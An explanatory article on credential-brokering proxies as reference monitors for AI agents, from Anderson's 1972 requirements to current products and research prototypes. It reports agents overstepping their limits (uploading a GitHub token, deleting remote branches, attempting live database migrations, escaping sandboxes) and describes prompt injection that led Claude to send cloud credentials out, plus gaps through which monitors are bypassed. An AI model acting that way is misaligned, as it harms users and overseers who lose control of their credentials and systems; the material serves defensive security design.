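# Credential-brokering proxies as reference monitors for AI agents

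## What a reference monitor is, and why agents' credentials need guarding

A credential-brokering proxy is a program that sits between an AI agent and the services the agent uses, such as a code repository, a mail account or a database. It holds the passwords, keys and access tokens that those services require and adds them to the agent's outgoing requests, so the agent can use a service without ever having the secret. A reference monitor, an idea from American military computing in the early 1970s, checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program may do. The idea came with three requirements that security standards still repeat: no access may avoid the check, the programs being checked must be unable to alter or disable the monitor, and the monitor must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

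### Agents and the secrets they use

An agent is a language model running in a loop. It chooses an action, such as calling a tool or running some code, sees the result, and chooses again. The model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, passes on its tool calls to be carried out and returns the results. Harnesses also make up for models' weaknesses. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it neared its context limit (the most text it can handle at once), so the engineers made the harness reset the context. They warn that the assumptions behind such fixes go stale as models improve. A harness therefore needs regular revision, which makes it harder to verify.

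Code that an agent writes usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can reach. Much of the useful work involves services outside the sandbox, which require proof of authority before they accept a request. That proof is a credential, a secret such as a password, an access token or an API key (a string that a service issues to a customer's program). Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* describes protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who checks that something the visitor possesses matches something the guard knows. A credential is what the visitor possesses, and most access tokens work for anyone who presents them.

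Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes an older layout in which the agent and its running code sat right next to the user's credentials. That is risky even if nobody wishes the user harm. The best-known danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the text makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. An agent that holds a key can then hand it over. The programmer Simon Willison distinguishes prompt injection from agents doing damage by accident, and worries more about prompt injection.

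Leaks into logs need no attacker at all. Anthropic's newer system keeps an append-only record of every model call, tool call and result, which is useful for reconstructing what an agent did. If a command in a system like that prints a key, the key goes into the record and stays there for anyone who can read it. (Anthropic keeps the sandbox in its newer system away from the credentials, which makes that accident less likely.)

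An agent's own misjudgment is also a risk. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, and in one entry an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. Another agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are lines of development in a shared code repository. A third attempted migrations, meaning changes to how a database stores its data, on a database in live use. Asking a human to approve each step offers limited protection, because users accept 93% of permission requests from Anthropic's coding tool.

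Hiding the token from the agent would have prevented the upload, because the agent could not have uploaded a token it never had. The deleted branches and attempted migrations were misuses of working access, and a proxy that only hid the secret would have attached it to those requests as it would to any others. To stop them, the proxy would have had to check each request against what the agent is allowed to do, which is the job of a reference monitor.

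### The user who is already inside

James Anderson (1972) set out the idea of a reference monitor in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force on behalf of a panel of ten specialists from universities, industry and government. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but no system on the market could safely keep them apart. It therefore used separate machines or cleared every user to the level of the most secret file on the system. The panel guessed that solving the problem might save 20 to 40 percent of the cost of running computers that handled classified data.

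Most computer security at the time used locked rooms, procedures and encrypted lines to keep strangers away from the machine. Anderson was concerned with a malicious user who has legitimate access and can write programs. A barrier around the whole system does not stop such a user, so the defence has to be in whatever controls the running of programs. It must limit each program's references to those that an external authority has approved for the user it runs for.

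The companion volume, Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), explains that the panel settled on the phrase "malicious user" because it spared them arguments about motive, since a foreign spy and a disgruntled clerk call for the same defence. This reasoning applies fairly well to AI agents. An agent may send a harmful request because of injected text, because it misunderstood its task, or because it is working against its overseers, and the same check on the request can be used in every case.

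The risk also depends on how much the user can program. Anderson thought in 1972 that even existing machines could support a reasonably secure query system, in which users can only put questions to a database, as long as those users couldn't do general programming and the system's builders could be trusted. Users with fewer tools are less dangerous, though they can still probe for flaws with nonsense commands and unexpected interruptions. An agent restricted to a few fixed tools resembles the query user, while one that writes and runs its own code is much closer to the general programmer, who was harder to defend against.

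Anderson doubted that testing a system or adding protections later would make it secure. "Tiger teams", groups hired to break into systems, had so far succeeded every time, and he pointed out that even a failed attempt would not show that a system was secure, because the team might have missed something. Some Air Force commands had written large software packages to mediate between applications and the operating system. Anderson thought these gave some security where no user was hostile, but little against a hostile programmer. A proxy is also an intermediary added to existing systems, so his scepticism is a fair starting point for judging one.

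### The access matrix and the three requirements

The basic idea is controlled sharing. A subject is anything that can access something, such as a user or a running program. An object is anything a subject can access, including data, programs, devices, memory and other subjects, since one program may be able to stop another. The authorized access can be written as a table, a format Anderson took from the computer scientists Graham and Denning. Each row is a subject, each column is an object, and each cell lists the kinds of access that the subject has to the object. Here is a small invented example for a coding agent and the engineer who runs it.

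| Subject | Code repository | Issue tracker | Live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | read, write to its own branch | read, comment | none |
| Engineer | read, write, delete branches | read, comment, close | read, migrate |

If the engineer gives the agent a personal access token that carries all of the engineer's rights, the agent gets the rights in the second row. The services treat its requests as the engineer's, regardless of the limits intended in the first row. Someone has to enforce those limits separately, either by issuing the agent a narrower token or by checking its requests before they reach the service.

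Anderson distinguished two terms that later writers often conflate. The reference monitor is the concept that every attempt by a program to access data, a device or another program must first pass a check against a list of the kinds of access the program is allowed. The reference validation mechanism is the combination of hardware and software that implements this concept. Strictly speaking, people install a reference validation mechanism rather than a reference monitor, and the mechanism may or may not meet the concept's requirements.

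To implement a reference monitor, a mechanism has to meet three requirements, the first of which is that it be tamper-proof. Anderson called the reason obvious, since if someone can tamper with the mechanism, its checks and any security that depends on them are worthless. In the second volume, he specified that this requirement covers alteration by hand as well as by program.

The second requirement, which security engineers now call complete mediation, is that every reference go through the mechanism. Anderson allowed that a designer might have to suspend the check for some group of programs. Those programs then become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to verify, so each exemption increases the amount of code that must be verified.

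The third requirement is that the mechanism be verifiable, which means small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness can be assured. Anderson argued that because the mechanism is the security of the system, it must be possible to establish that it works correctly in all cases and that no reference escapes it. Otherwise there is no basis for certifying the system as secure. Anderson's second volume goes further and requires that the mechanism be capable of proof. The third requirement supports the other two, because even if a very large mechanism were tamper-proof and checked every reference, nobody could know that it did.

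### GCOS III

Anderson gives an example of a system that looks protected but does not meet the requirements. The HIS 635, a Honeywell mainframe running the GCOS III operating system, had a hardware bounds register that confined a user's program to its own area of memory. Anderson accepted this as a kind of reference monitoring.

But programs also had to read input and write output, and for that they called the GCOS III supervisor, the privileged core of the operating system. While the supervisor worked for a program, it was in effect an extension of that program's user. Most of the supervisor ran in supervisor state, in which the hardware suspended the bounds check. References it made for the user in that state were therefore not checked, which violates the second requirement.

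Anderson rejected the view that GCOS III, which decides what to do on the user's behalf, is itself the reference validation mechanism. With its supporting software it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, so it was far too large for anyone to analyse and test completely. As evidence that it could not protect itself, he noted only that several attempts to penetrate it had succeeded. He added that similar criticism applied to every other commercial system.

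The designers of such systems had practical reasons for suspending the check. An operating system has to reach all of memory to manage it, and Anderson noted that most machines offered no convenient way to confine a service routine to the memory of the user who had called it. Often the routine could not determine who the caller was. A program in that position can use its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Anderson proposed running most of the operating system with only the authority of the user it was serving at the moment. That would leave a small remainder, the security kernel, for people to prove correct.

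Calling a proxy a reference monitor raises the same dilemma as mainframe I/O. If the mechanism is only the few lines of code that check requests and attach credentials, there may be other routes to the service outside it. Including everything that closes those routes, such as the sandbox, the network rules and the underlying operating system, may make the mechanism too big to verify.

### What the concept leaves out

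In describing the reference monitor, Anderson explicitly assumed that the system has positively identified every user at all times. He also assumed that the machine, its storage media and its terminals are physically secure, that communications between users and the system are protected, and that the hardware works properly or tolerates its own faults. He believed that existing technology could provide the identification, physical security and protected communications. He could not rule out hardware faults, but experience with large shared systems suggested that they seldom affected security.

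A proxy needs the same things from its surroundings. For example, it can't look up the right row of the matrix without the identity of the agent that sent the request.

Someone outside the mechanism also decides which permissions it enforces. If an administrator grants a coding agent the right to migrate the live database, even a flawless mechanism will allow the migration. Anderson worried that a programmer could leave a "trap door" in the software that would later switch the controls off. He therefore wanted staff with security clearances to write the security code in a secure environment, and he wanted some independent assurance about the compilers that translated it.

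Anderson considered the dimensions of the network security problem unknown and recommended more research. In the second volume, he warned that an untrustworthy computer on a network might collect classified data from the others "by making apparently legitimate requests". A credential-brokering proxy handles only requests from one machine to another, so it works in the area where the 1972 report had the least to offer.

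### Later statements of the standard

Three years after Anderson, Saltzer and Schroeder published eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which bear directly on agents' credentials. One of these, complete mediation, requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They noted that this rule applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running, and that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. It also calls for skepticism about saving time by remembering the results of earlier checks, since the system must update those results whenever someone's authority changes.

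Least privilege means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error, the kind of harm recorded in Anthropic's incident log. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege. Least privilege is why the agent's row in the matrix above is shorter than the engineer's.

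Economy of mechanism, another of the eight principles, is a further argument for Anderson's third requirement. Mistakes that open an unwanted path do not show up in normal use, because normal users do not look for improper paths. Finding these mistakes takes line-by-line inspection, which only works on something small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a sign of possible trouble and a reason to look harder at the design.

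In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) counted least privilege among the staples of information security but wrote that simplicity and complete mediation "have failed to thrive". Those two principles correspond closely to Anderson's requirements that the mechanism be small and impossible to bypass, so a proxy that met both would do better than most security software.

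Anderson's wording nonetheless survives almost unchanged in American government standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists security controls for organizations to choose from in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). One of these controls, AC-25, is named "Reference Monitor". Under AC-25, an organization implements a reference monitor for access policies it chooses. The monitor must be tamper-proof, "always invoked" and small enough for people to analyse and test. As in 1972, there must be assurance that the analysis and testing are complete. NIST did not change AC-25 in a minor release of the catalogue in August 2025.

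According to NIST, tamper-proofing keeps determined adversaries from compromising the mechanism, and constant invocation keeps them from bypassing it. Smallness "helps to ensure" that analysis and testing will find any latent flaws. Anderson takes a stronger view, that without smallness there is no basis for certification at all.

NIST also describes the mechanism as a key component of an operating system, whereas a proxy is normally a separate program, often on a separate machine. A narrow reading of AC-25 would therefore exclude it. But NIST's glossary supports a broader reading. Its entry for *general reference monitor concept*, which cites Anderson's report as a source, covers "any mechanism that enforces a constraint". A proxy that decides which of an agent's requests will carry a credential enforces a constraint, though this leaves open whether it can also meet all three requirements.

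## How a credential-brokering proxy handles a request

Suppose a coding agent needs the list of open issues in a GitHub repository. GitHub requires a valid access token, but the agent has only a placeholder, such as `__github_token__`, where programs normally look for the real token. *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, from Infisical, which makes software for storing secrets, traces a request like this through the company's open-source proxy, Agent Vault. Other products follow broadly the same sequence but differ in the details.

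### One request from start to finish

The agent sends an ordinary web request to GitHub with the placeholder in the `Authorization` header, which normally carries a credential. The request goes to the proxy first because the operator has set `HTTPS_PROXY` to the proxy's address, and most networking software follows that setting. A separate control, such as a firewall, has to stop programs that ignore the setting from bypassing the proxy.

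The proxy then identifies the agent. In OneCLI, another open-source proxy, each agent has its own access token, which it sends in a header reserved for proxies. Other designs use a token that identifies the agent's current session. These tokens are also credentials, but they work only at the proxy, so a thief who cannot reach it cannot use them. Infisical therefore advises operators to keep the proxy on a private network. At a public address, it could relay authenticated requests for anyone on the internet.

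Next, the proxy looks for a rule that covers this agent and this destination. In this step it acts as a reference monitor, with the rules as its access matrix. A rule that matches only the host, `api.github.com`, applies equally to reading an issue and deleting a branch, because both requests go to that host. OneCLI can also match the path, the part of the address after the host name. Its rules can block a request, limit an agent's request rate, or hold a request for human approval.

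If the rules allow the request, the proxy fetches the real token, decrypts it and substitutes it for the placeholder. According to OneCLI's *How it works*, the gateway checks the policy first, so it never decrypts a secret for a blocked request. The gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses the same order. The proxy then forwards the edited request to GitHub, which handles it like any other authenticated request, and passes the response back to the agent.

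The proxy also writes a log entry. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the policy decision and which stored connection the agent used, and removing from the entry any authorization headers, cookies and secrets in the address. Otherwise, the real token could end up in the proxy's log.

### Why the proxy has to decrypt web traffic

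Almost all services that accept credentials use HTTPS, which encrypts web requests between the sending program and the server using Transport Layer Security (TLS). A simple proxy that relays HTTPS can read the name of the host the agent is connecting to, but the data it then passes along is encrypted. It can block connections to certain hosts, but it can't see the path or replace a placeholder in a header.

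A credential-brokering proxy acts as the end point of the agent's encrypted connection. It decrypts the request, checks and edits it, and encrypts it again for a second connection to the real service, such as GitHub. Engineers call the decryption step TLS termination. The proxy has to present a certificate (a digital proof of identity) in the service's name, and the operator has to configure the agent's software to trust whoever signed it. Man-in-the-middle attacks use the same technique, but here the operator has set it up on purpose.

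NVIDIA's *Providers*, part of the documentation for its agent sandbox OpenShell, explains that a proxy that doesn't terminate TLS forwards traffic it cannot read, so the service receives the placeholder instead of the real credential. The secret stays safe, but the proxy has checked only the request's destination.

The agent can also address the proxy directly. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which each agent's container has a companion container, or sidecar, that holds the credentials. To call Anthropic's model, the agent sends its request to the sidecar's local address. The sidecar adds the key and forwards the request to Anthropic. It also limits the rate, size and destinations of requests. Because the agent contacts the sidecar at its own address, the sidecar doesn't have to impersonate another server, but someone has to point each of the agent's tools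 at the new address. Infisical prefers interception because agents can keep using their existing tools.

With either method, the proxy can read everything the agent and the service send each other. It needs that access to judge requests in any detail. But before calling the proxy a reference monitor, someone would also have to verify its code for encrypting traffic and interpreting web requests.

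### Where placeholders stop working

Substitution works only if the agent's software sends the secret word for word. Some services, including Amazon Web Services, expect the client to compute a signature from the secret and send only the signature. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, the documentation for its placeholder system, warns that such a client will sign with the placeholder and produce an invalid signature. OpenAI's similar system has the same limitation, and the company advises developers to keep these credentials in their own application and give the agent a tool that performs the whole operation.

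Some services also return new credentials in their responses. For example, a program might send a long-lived secret and get back a session token that lasts an hour. Anthropic's system replaces placeholders only in outgoing requests, so the returned token reaches the sandbox unredacted and the agent has a working credential. Anthropic tells customers to carry out such exchanges themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

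Products differ in which parts of a request they search for placeholders. Infisical's Agent Vault replaces a placeholder wherever it appears, so Infisical doesn't have to program it with every service's conventions. OpenShell searches the headers and address but not the body, which is the main content of a request. Anthropic lets customers choose headers, the body or both, with both as the default. It considers the body riskier because agents often assemble it from the material they are working on.

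If OpenShell finds a placeholder it can't resolve, it rejects the request. Anthropic's system forwards the request with the placeholder still in it. Neither choice exposes the real secret, but rejecting the request keeps the placeholder out of other companies' logs.

### Three models for brokering credentials

*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) describes three ways to keep long-lived secrets away from agents, one of which is a proxy that makes every call for them. Hartman, of the cybersecurity training organization SANS Institute, uses "broker" for the whole system that holds credentials and controls their use.

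| Model | What the agent gets | Who calls the service | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: proxy gateway | No credential for the service | The broker | Every call takes two network hops; the proxy is a single point of failure and a bottleneck at scale; it must understand each service's request format |
| B: short-lived token minting | A temporary token with narrow permissions | The agent | The agent holds a working credential until it expires; the service must support such tokens, and its token system determines how narrow they can be |
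| C: credential wrapping | The real long-lived credential, which the broker revokes after the task or a time limit | The agent | The weakest isolation of the three; if revocation fails, the credential stays live indefinitely |

Hartman recommends model B wherever the service can issue short-lived tokens. Model A is a fallback for services that can't, and model C is a last resort for old systems. Hartman promises in the introduction that the agent never holds real credentials, but that is true only of model A.

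The case for B is mostly practical. The agent calls the service directly, so the broker doesn't slow down those calls, and the big cloud providers already issue such tokens on a very large scale. The service also enforces the token's limits, and it has more information about its own operations than a general-purpose proxy could have.

Model B is a poor fit for complete mediation, however. The broker can check every request under model A, but under model B it checks only when it issues the token, and the agent can then do anything the token permits without the broker seeing it. The token works like a remembered result of an earlier check, and Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted relying on such results. Hartman accepts that revocation will always take some time to reach services that cache their authorization decisions.

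Short lifetimes should keep this window small. Hartman suggests seconds to minutes, and the draft includes an example request for 60 seconds. Real services are less flexible. AWS temporary role credentials last at least 15 minutes, and GitHub's installation tokens for apps expire after an hour. Hartman lists both platforms as able to support model B. A broker can restrict a GitHub token to particular repositories and permissions, but an agent can still do a lot of damage to one repository in an hour.

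The draft is an individual proposal with no official standing. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. This one was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and Hartman doesn't appear to have published a new version.

The nearest thing to a successor to Hartman's draft is Sweeney's *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (2026). Sweeney calls Hartman's draft the closest work architecturally, but makes the proxy the normal route. The agent gets a delegation token that lists specific operations and resources, such as listing and reading the files in one Google Drive folder, with a maximum of ten calls. The agent presents the token to a server, which checks each operation against the token, calls the service with the stored credential and returns only the response. Sweeney's draft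 is also an individual proposal, and it expires on 29 January 2027.

### How Hartman's broker decides

Hartman splits the broker into two parts. The policy decision point decides whether to grant a request and has no access to credentials. The credential delivery point takes credentials from the vault and issues tokens, but acts only on approvals that the decision point has signed. An attacker who took over the decision point would not get the stored credentials, although they could approve requests that should be denied. The split may also make verification easier, because people can analyse the decision logic separately from the code that handles secrets.

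An agent requests access by sending a task request envelope, a signed record of what it wants to do. In Hartman's example, an agent asks to post a message in the #engineering Slack channel. The envelope includes the agent's identity, which comes from SPIFFE, a standard for giving running programs short-lived identity documents. It also includes the permission the agent wants, how long the agent wants it for, and a justification, in this case posting a weekly summary.

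Hartman forbids the decision point from using the agent's justification, since a compromised agent could write whatever was most persuasive. The decision point considers the agent's identity, whether policy allows the action, and whether the request fits the agent's past behaviour. Hartman concludes that a correct implementation has no remaining risk from manipulative justifications. But human approvers in the same design do see the justification, so an agent could still use it to persuade them.

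Requests fall into three approval tiers:

- The broker approves low-risk requests automatically if policy already authorizes them and they match the agent's usual behaviour. Hartman wants this to take less than 10 milliseconds.
- Requests that carry moderate risk or depart from the usual pattern go to a human as a notification. If nobody answers within a set time, five minutes by default, the broker denies them.
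- For destructive or administrator-level actions, the human must also pass a multi-factor check with a security key or similar device. Codes sent by text message don't count.

Human approvers may accept nearly everything, as users of Anthropic's coding tool do. Hartman proposes sending each request to the team that owns the agent, limiting how many requests an agent can make, and forcing approvers to pause after a run of approvals. The system would also occasionally present a harmless request as suspicious to check that the approver is paying attention. Hartman concedes that these measures reduce the problem without eliminating it.

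In model B, the tiers also apply only when the agent asks for a token. On GitHub, the permission that lets an app push code also lets it delete branches, unless the repository's own rules protect them. An agent with a token for routine work could delete a branch without triggering the strictest tier. To catch that, the broker would have to see the request to delete the branch, as it does in model A.

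Someone who copied an ordinary access token from the agent's memory could use it elsewhere until it expired. To prevent this, Hartman uses DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), a 2023 internet specification for binding a token to a cryptographic key. The agent creates a key pair, keeps the private key and gives the public key to the broker, which binds the token to it. For each request, the agent signs a proof with the private key, and the service checks the proof along with the token. As Sweeney explains, the proof covers the request's address and method (reading and deleting are different methods), so nobody can reuse it for another operation.

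A thief would then need both the token and the private key. DPoP doesn't stop an agent from misusing its own token, because the agent can sign its own requests. For services that don't support DPoP, Hartman has a model A proxy check the proof before adding the real credential. The draft is inconsistent about whether DPoP is mandatory. Its security section requires DPoP, but its minimum version of the system leaves it out.

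### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents is a hosted service for long-running agents that Anthropic described in April 2026. The company's older layout kept credentials beside the running code, and an attacker who obtained the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and delegate work to them. Anthropic considered issuing narrower tokens, but that would have relied on assumptions about what the model couldn't do with limited access, and models keep improving. Instead, it keeps the tokens out of the sandbox's reach, using two patterns.

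In the pattern for code repositories, Anthropic uses the repository's access token to copy the repository into each sandbox when it starts. It also adds the token to the local Git remote, the address that the version-control program Git uses to exchange changes with the original repository. The agent can then push and pull code without handling the token. A token in a Git remote is normally stored in a file that code in the sandbox could read. Anthropic says that tokens are never reachable from the sandbox, but doesn't explain how it protects this one. It also doesn't mention checking what the agent pushes, so this pattern may hide the credential without monitoring its use.

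The other pattern puts a vault behind a proxy, for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. The vault holds the users' OAuth tokens, which let a program act for a user without the user's password. When the model calls a tool, the call goes to a dedicated proxy with a session token. The proxy uses that token to find the right credentials in the vault and calls the external service itself, so even the harness never has the credentials. This is close to Hartman's model A. The agent doesn't need a placeholder because it asks for a tool instead of writing the web request.

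Anthropic's current documentation adds the placeholder system for command-line programs and other software that calls services directly. Customers can restrict each secret to a list of hosts, which Anthropic strongly recommends, or allow it for any host. If a customer replaces or deletes a credential, running sessions pick up the change without a restart because the system periodically looks credentials up again. In OpenAI's version, a replacement secret takes effect only in a new session. Anthropic's approach is closer to what Saltzer and Schroeder wanted, since a change of authority reaches agents that are already running.

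### Other designs and a small test

OpenAI keeps one list of the hosts that a sandbox may contact and another of the hosts that may receive a particular secret. An agent can therefore read a public website without the proxy attaching a GitHub token to the request.

OpenShell has a separate route for calls to the AI model. As NVIDIA's *Which agent sandbox injects credentials at the gateway level* explains, the sandbox sends these calls to a special internal address. A router outside the sandbox removes any credentials that came with the call and adds the operator's, so code in the sandbox can't choose which account the call uses.

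Infisical's *Agent Proxy* introduces a commercial successor to Agent Vault that stores no secrets and fetches them from the company's secrets manager as needed. The proxy and the agent have separate identities, each with only the permissions it needs. The proxy still both applies the rules and handles the secrets, two jobs that Hartman would separate.

Most of these accounts are the makers' own descriptions and include no test results. Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI, however, tested their company's product, Corvic Security Vault, in September 2026. An authenticated request to GitHub succeeded even though the code in the sandbox had no token. The researchers found no credentials in the sandbox's environment settings or in the usual credential files. They also sent requests to three "echo" services, which return whatever they receive, and confirmed that the proxy had not attached the token.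 All 16 checks gave the expected security result, but a connection to an economic data service failed because the vault put the key in a header and the service reads it from the URL.

Sixteen checks by the product's own makers are modest evidence, and they did not cover redirects or a compromised destination. The researchers' assessment of the vault's limits is more informative. They scored eight threats by likelihood and impact, out of a maximum of 25, with and without the vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are judgements rather than measurements, but the reasoning is sound, because a token with write access keeps that access wherever it is stored. Kenney and colleagues therefore recommend a further check, outside the model, on each request's details, such as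 its host, method and path.

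## Two views: a monitor in its own right, or one boundary among several

Designers disagree about where to put the further check that Kenney and colleagues recommend, and how much it can cover. Those who hold the monitor view argue that the proxy can be a reference monitor in Anderson's full sense if it is the agent's only way out and the agent can't interfere with it. Those who hold the layered view argue that guarding credentials is necessary but covers only part of what a monitor must check, so the harness and the network need their own checks.

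Both sides agree that an instruction to the model cannot serve as the monitor. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compares agents with operating systems, explains that a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control, so that text can override the rule. A second model acting as the monitor has a similar weakness, because it still reads text that the agent controls. The paper therefore requires a monitor outside the model, but adds that this isn't sufficient, because the monitor must also check every path.

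### Anthropic's structural argument

Least privilege suggests giving the agent a token that can do very little. Anthropic objects that narrowing a token assumes something about what the model can't do with the remaining access, and "Claude is getting increasingly smart". The context resets in the company's harness had already become useless with Claude Opus 4.5. An unnecessary reset only wastes effort, but a wrong assumption about a token could leave open a route the engineers thought they had closed.

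If the sandbox cannot reach the token, nobody has to guess what the model could do with it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) makes the more general point that credentials that never enter the sandbox cannot be stolen from it, whether the cause is a careless user, a model that finds an unexpected route to its goal, or an outside attacker.

Defences inside the model are weaker because they only make bad behaviour less likely. In one test, prompt injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5 to 6% of the time when the attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt, and Claude sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing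 unusual to detect. If the credentials had been out of Claude's reach, the attack would have failed in all 25 runs.

The structural argument still relies on an assumption about the model, since a more capable model may be better at escaping the sandbox. Anthropic reports that Claude models have done so to finish a task. Once the proxy checks requests, the operator also has to define narrow permissions again. A rule that lets an agent read and comment on issues rests on a guess about what the agent can do by reading and commenting. The proxy still has an advantage over a narrow token, because the agent can't take its authority elsewhere and the operator can tighten the rule at any time. But the structural argument mainly supports hiding secrets. Whether the proxy is a reference monitor depends on how well it checks their use.

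### The Agentic Reference Monitor

The most explicit claim to all three of Anderson's properties comes from Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*. Chinaei, an independent researcher, built the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a program that sits between an agent and the MCP servers that provide its tools. ARM puts each tool call through four layers of checks and forwards it only if no layer objects:

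- Fixed limits. For example, ARM refuses arguments longer than 10,000 characters, paths to sensitive files, and text that looks like a credential.
- A check on where the call's inputs came from, using a graph of earlier calls and their results.
- Restrictions that ARM derives from each tool's description of its inputs, such as a length limit on free-text fields.
- The operator's own rules, such as which tools the session may use.

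Chinaei argues that ARM provides complete mediation because it is the only proxy between the agent and its tools, so every call must pass through its evaluation function. Chinaei considers ARM tamper-proof because it runs in a separate process and the agent cannot change the rules, the graph or the session's permissions. Chinaei also considers it verifiable because each layer follows fixed rules, no language model takes part in the decision, and people can analyse and test each layer separately.

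The paper gives the size of the enforcement code as about 910 lines of Python, but the modules it lists total about 1,150 lines, excluding a component that Chinaei kept only for comparison. Both figures are far smaller than the 200,000 or more instructions of GCOS III, although neither includes the Python interpreter or the underlying operating system.

ARM provides complete mediation only if the operator routes every tool call through it. Chinaei calls this "an operational assumption, not a property that code alone can guarantee", and the experiments don't test it. Chinaei wrote three attack scenarios to show the benefits of tracking where data came from and what an agent can infer from a refusal. ARM blocked all three in under a millisecond each, and a simpler version missed them all. The tests used no live model, and Chinaei did not measure how often ARM would block legitimate calls. ARM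 also isn't designed to hold the agent's credentials, so an agent that had a key and another route to the service could bypass ARM.

### A test on 48 attacks

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, March 2026) gives more figures on how well a check on tool calls performs. AEGIS works with 14 agent frameworks (software libraries for building agents). After a developer adds two lines of code to a Python agent, an AEGIS component modifies the libraries the agent uses to communicate with the model. When the model's response contains a tool call, the component pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate gateway.

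The gateway works in three stages. It first extracts all the text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep. If there is too much to extract, it treats the call as suspicious. It then compares the text with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, sensitive files and personal data. The content of the arguments counts for more than the tool's name, so a dangerous call can't get through just because the tool has a harmless name. In the last stage, the gateway applies the operator's policies and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. The agent pauses for up to five minutes while it waits for the human.

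AEGIS blocked all 48 attack instances in the test. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembled one of the attack patterns. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

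The perfect blocking rate is less impressive than it sounds, because Yuan and colleagues assembled the attacks from documented techniques in largely the same categories as the patterns. They acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants. A bigger problem for the monitor view is that AEGIS trusts the component in the agent's program and does not cover calls that bypass it. The overhead of checking every call looks acceptable, but the study didn't test whether every call reaches the check.

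Claims of complete mediation are easy to get wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a gateway in the kernel of an experimental operating system, originally claimed that the gateway mediated all 123 paths from the agent to the system. A later count found 59 paths, of which the gateway mediated 43, and the author withdrew the claim. The revised paper claims complete mediation for only two kinds of call and discloses six system-call paths that are still unchecked.

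### Making the proxy the only way out

Holding the credentials gives a proxy an advantage over ARM and AEGIS. An agent that bypasses a credential-brokering proxy reaches the service with a placeholder credential or none, so the service rejects the request. The service in effect enforces part of the complete mediation requirement. If a service requires a credential, the operator doesn't have to block every network route to it, as long as the agent can't get another working credential. This is probably the best argument for the monitor view.

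*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a broker for agents that change production infrastructure, such as a company's cloud firewalls. A separate authority first certifies the agent's proposed change. When the agent asks to carry it out, the broker checks that the request matches the certificate, that the certificate is still valid and unused, and that the target hasn't changed since certification. In the paper's example, an agent has approval to open a firewall port for a new service, but someone decommissions that part of the network first, so the broker refuses. If all the checks pass, the broker creates a short-lived credential for that one change, makes the change itself and signs a record of the result.

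He and Yu's guarantee requires that no agent hold a standing credential that can change production, and that the target services reject changes from any identity except the broker's own and the temporary ones it creates. Emergency accounts for human staff are outside the scheme. The guarantee covers only changes, so it wouldn't stop an agent from reading confidential data by another route.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a credential broker that "acts as a reference monitor". The agent asks the broker for a capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and authorizes its use. A capability might allow only one type of web request, to one path on one host, with a body in a fixed format. It works only in the session for which the broker issued it. The broker makes the request on the agent's behalf.

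Jin and colleagues tested CapSeal with prompts designed to extract an API key. Two comparison systems that gave the agent the key leaked it every time, and CapSeal never did. They also tested whether an agent could use a credential where it shouldn't, for example at the wrong host. No unauthorized use succeeded under CapSeal or the comparison systems. The experiment is therefore good evidence that CapSeal hides keys, but it can't show that its checks prevent misuse.

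*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest towards making the proxy the agent's only exit. The researchers, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, cite OpenAI's reports of agents escaping several kinds of sandbox during training. They assume that the agent has already escaped and taken control of the operating system around it, and that the computer's main operating system may also be hostile and may be working with the agent.

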